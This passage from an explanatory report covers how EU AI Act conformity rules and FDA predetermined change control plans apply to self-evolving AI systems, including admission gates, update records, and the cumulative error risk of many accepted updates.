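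Before release, a high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Schnurr explains that a "substantial modification" legally makes it a new system that needs a new assessment. A change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

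The exception suits an evolving system whose limits the provider can state beforehand. The provider of a CV-screening agent could document that the agent may update its memory and ranking weights, that accuracy must stay above a certain level for every group of applicants, and that a fixed set of attacks must keep failing. The admission gate would enforce those limits. If evolution produced a tool for analysing applicants' video recordings, the gate would have to block it, because such a new function would probably be a substantial modification.

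It is much less clear whether a provider could simply document that the agent may write any tool that passes the gate. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and that even routine retraining or a supplier's new language model can be a borderline case. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines. Under existing guidance on EU product rules, a provider need not retest aspects that the modification didn't affect. But for an evolved agent, showing that an aspect is unaffected may take as much work as retesting it.

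The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An evolving system could therefore lose its exemption through its own updates, so its owner should keep records that show when that happened.

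### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

US law has allowed a similar arrangement for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it applies to sell a device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

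The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the modifications might affect one another

The guidance permits automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals. But it recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan for a classifier that reads X-rays could cover retraining on images from new scanners, with minimum scores on a protected test set. A plan that let an evolutionary search change any layer of the network would probably be too vague. The manufacturer could run that search in its own laboratory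 and submit the best network as a new version.

For an evolving system, the two sets of rules differ in practice mainly in who judges the limits. The FDA reviews the plan, while the provider of a recruitment system in the EU generally does its own conformity assessment. Under either set of rules, the owner would need a gate that detects when an update falls outside the declared limits, and records of every accepted update and its test results.

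Neither the Act nor the FDA's guidance sets a maximum error rate for a whole series of updates. A manufacturer could follow its plan exactly, with a 1% error rate for each update, and still have a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 harmful updates. It may add a limit on the total error rate and a fixed baseline to the plan.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating changes to an agent as engineers treat changes to safety-critical software, which includes releasing them to a small share of users first and keeping a way to undo them. These precautions limit the damage when the gate passes a bad version. But restoring the old version of the accounts agent won't recover a payment or remove a poisoned tool that the purchasing agent has already copied.
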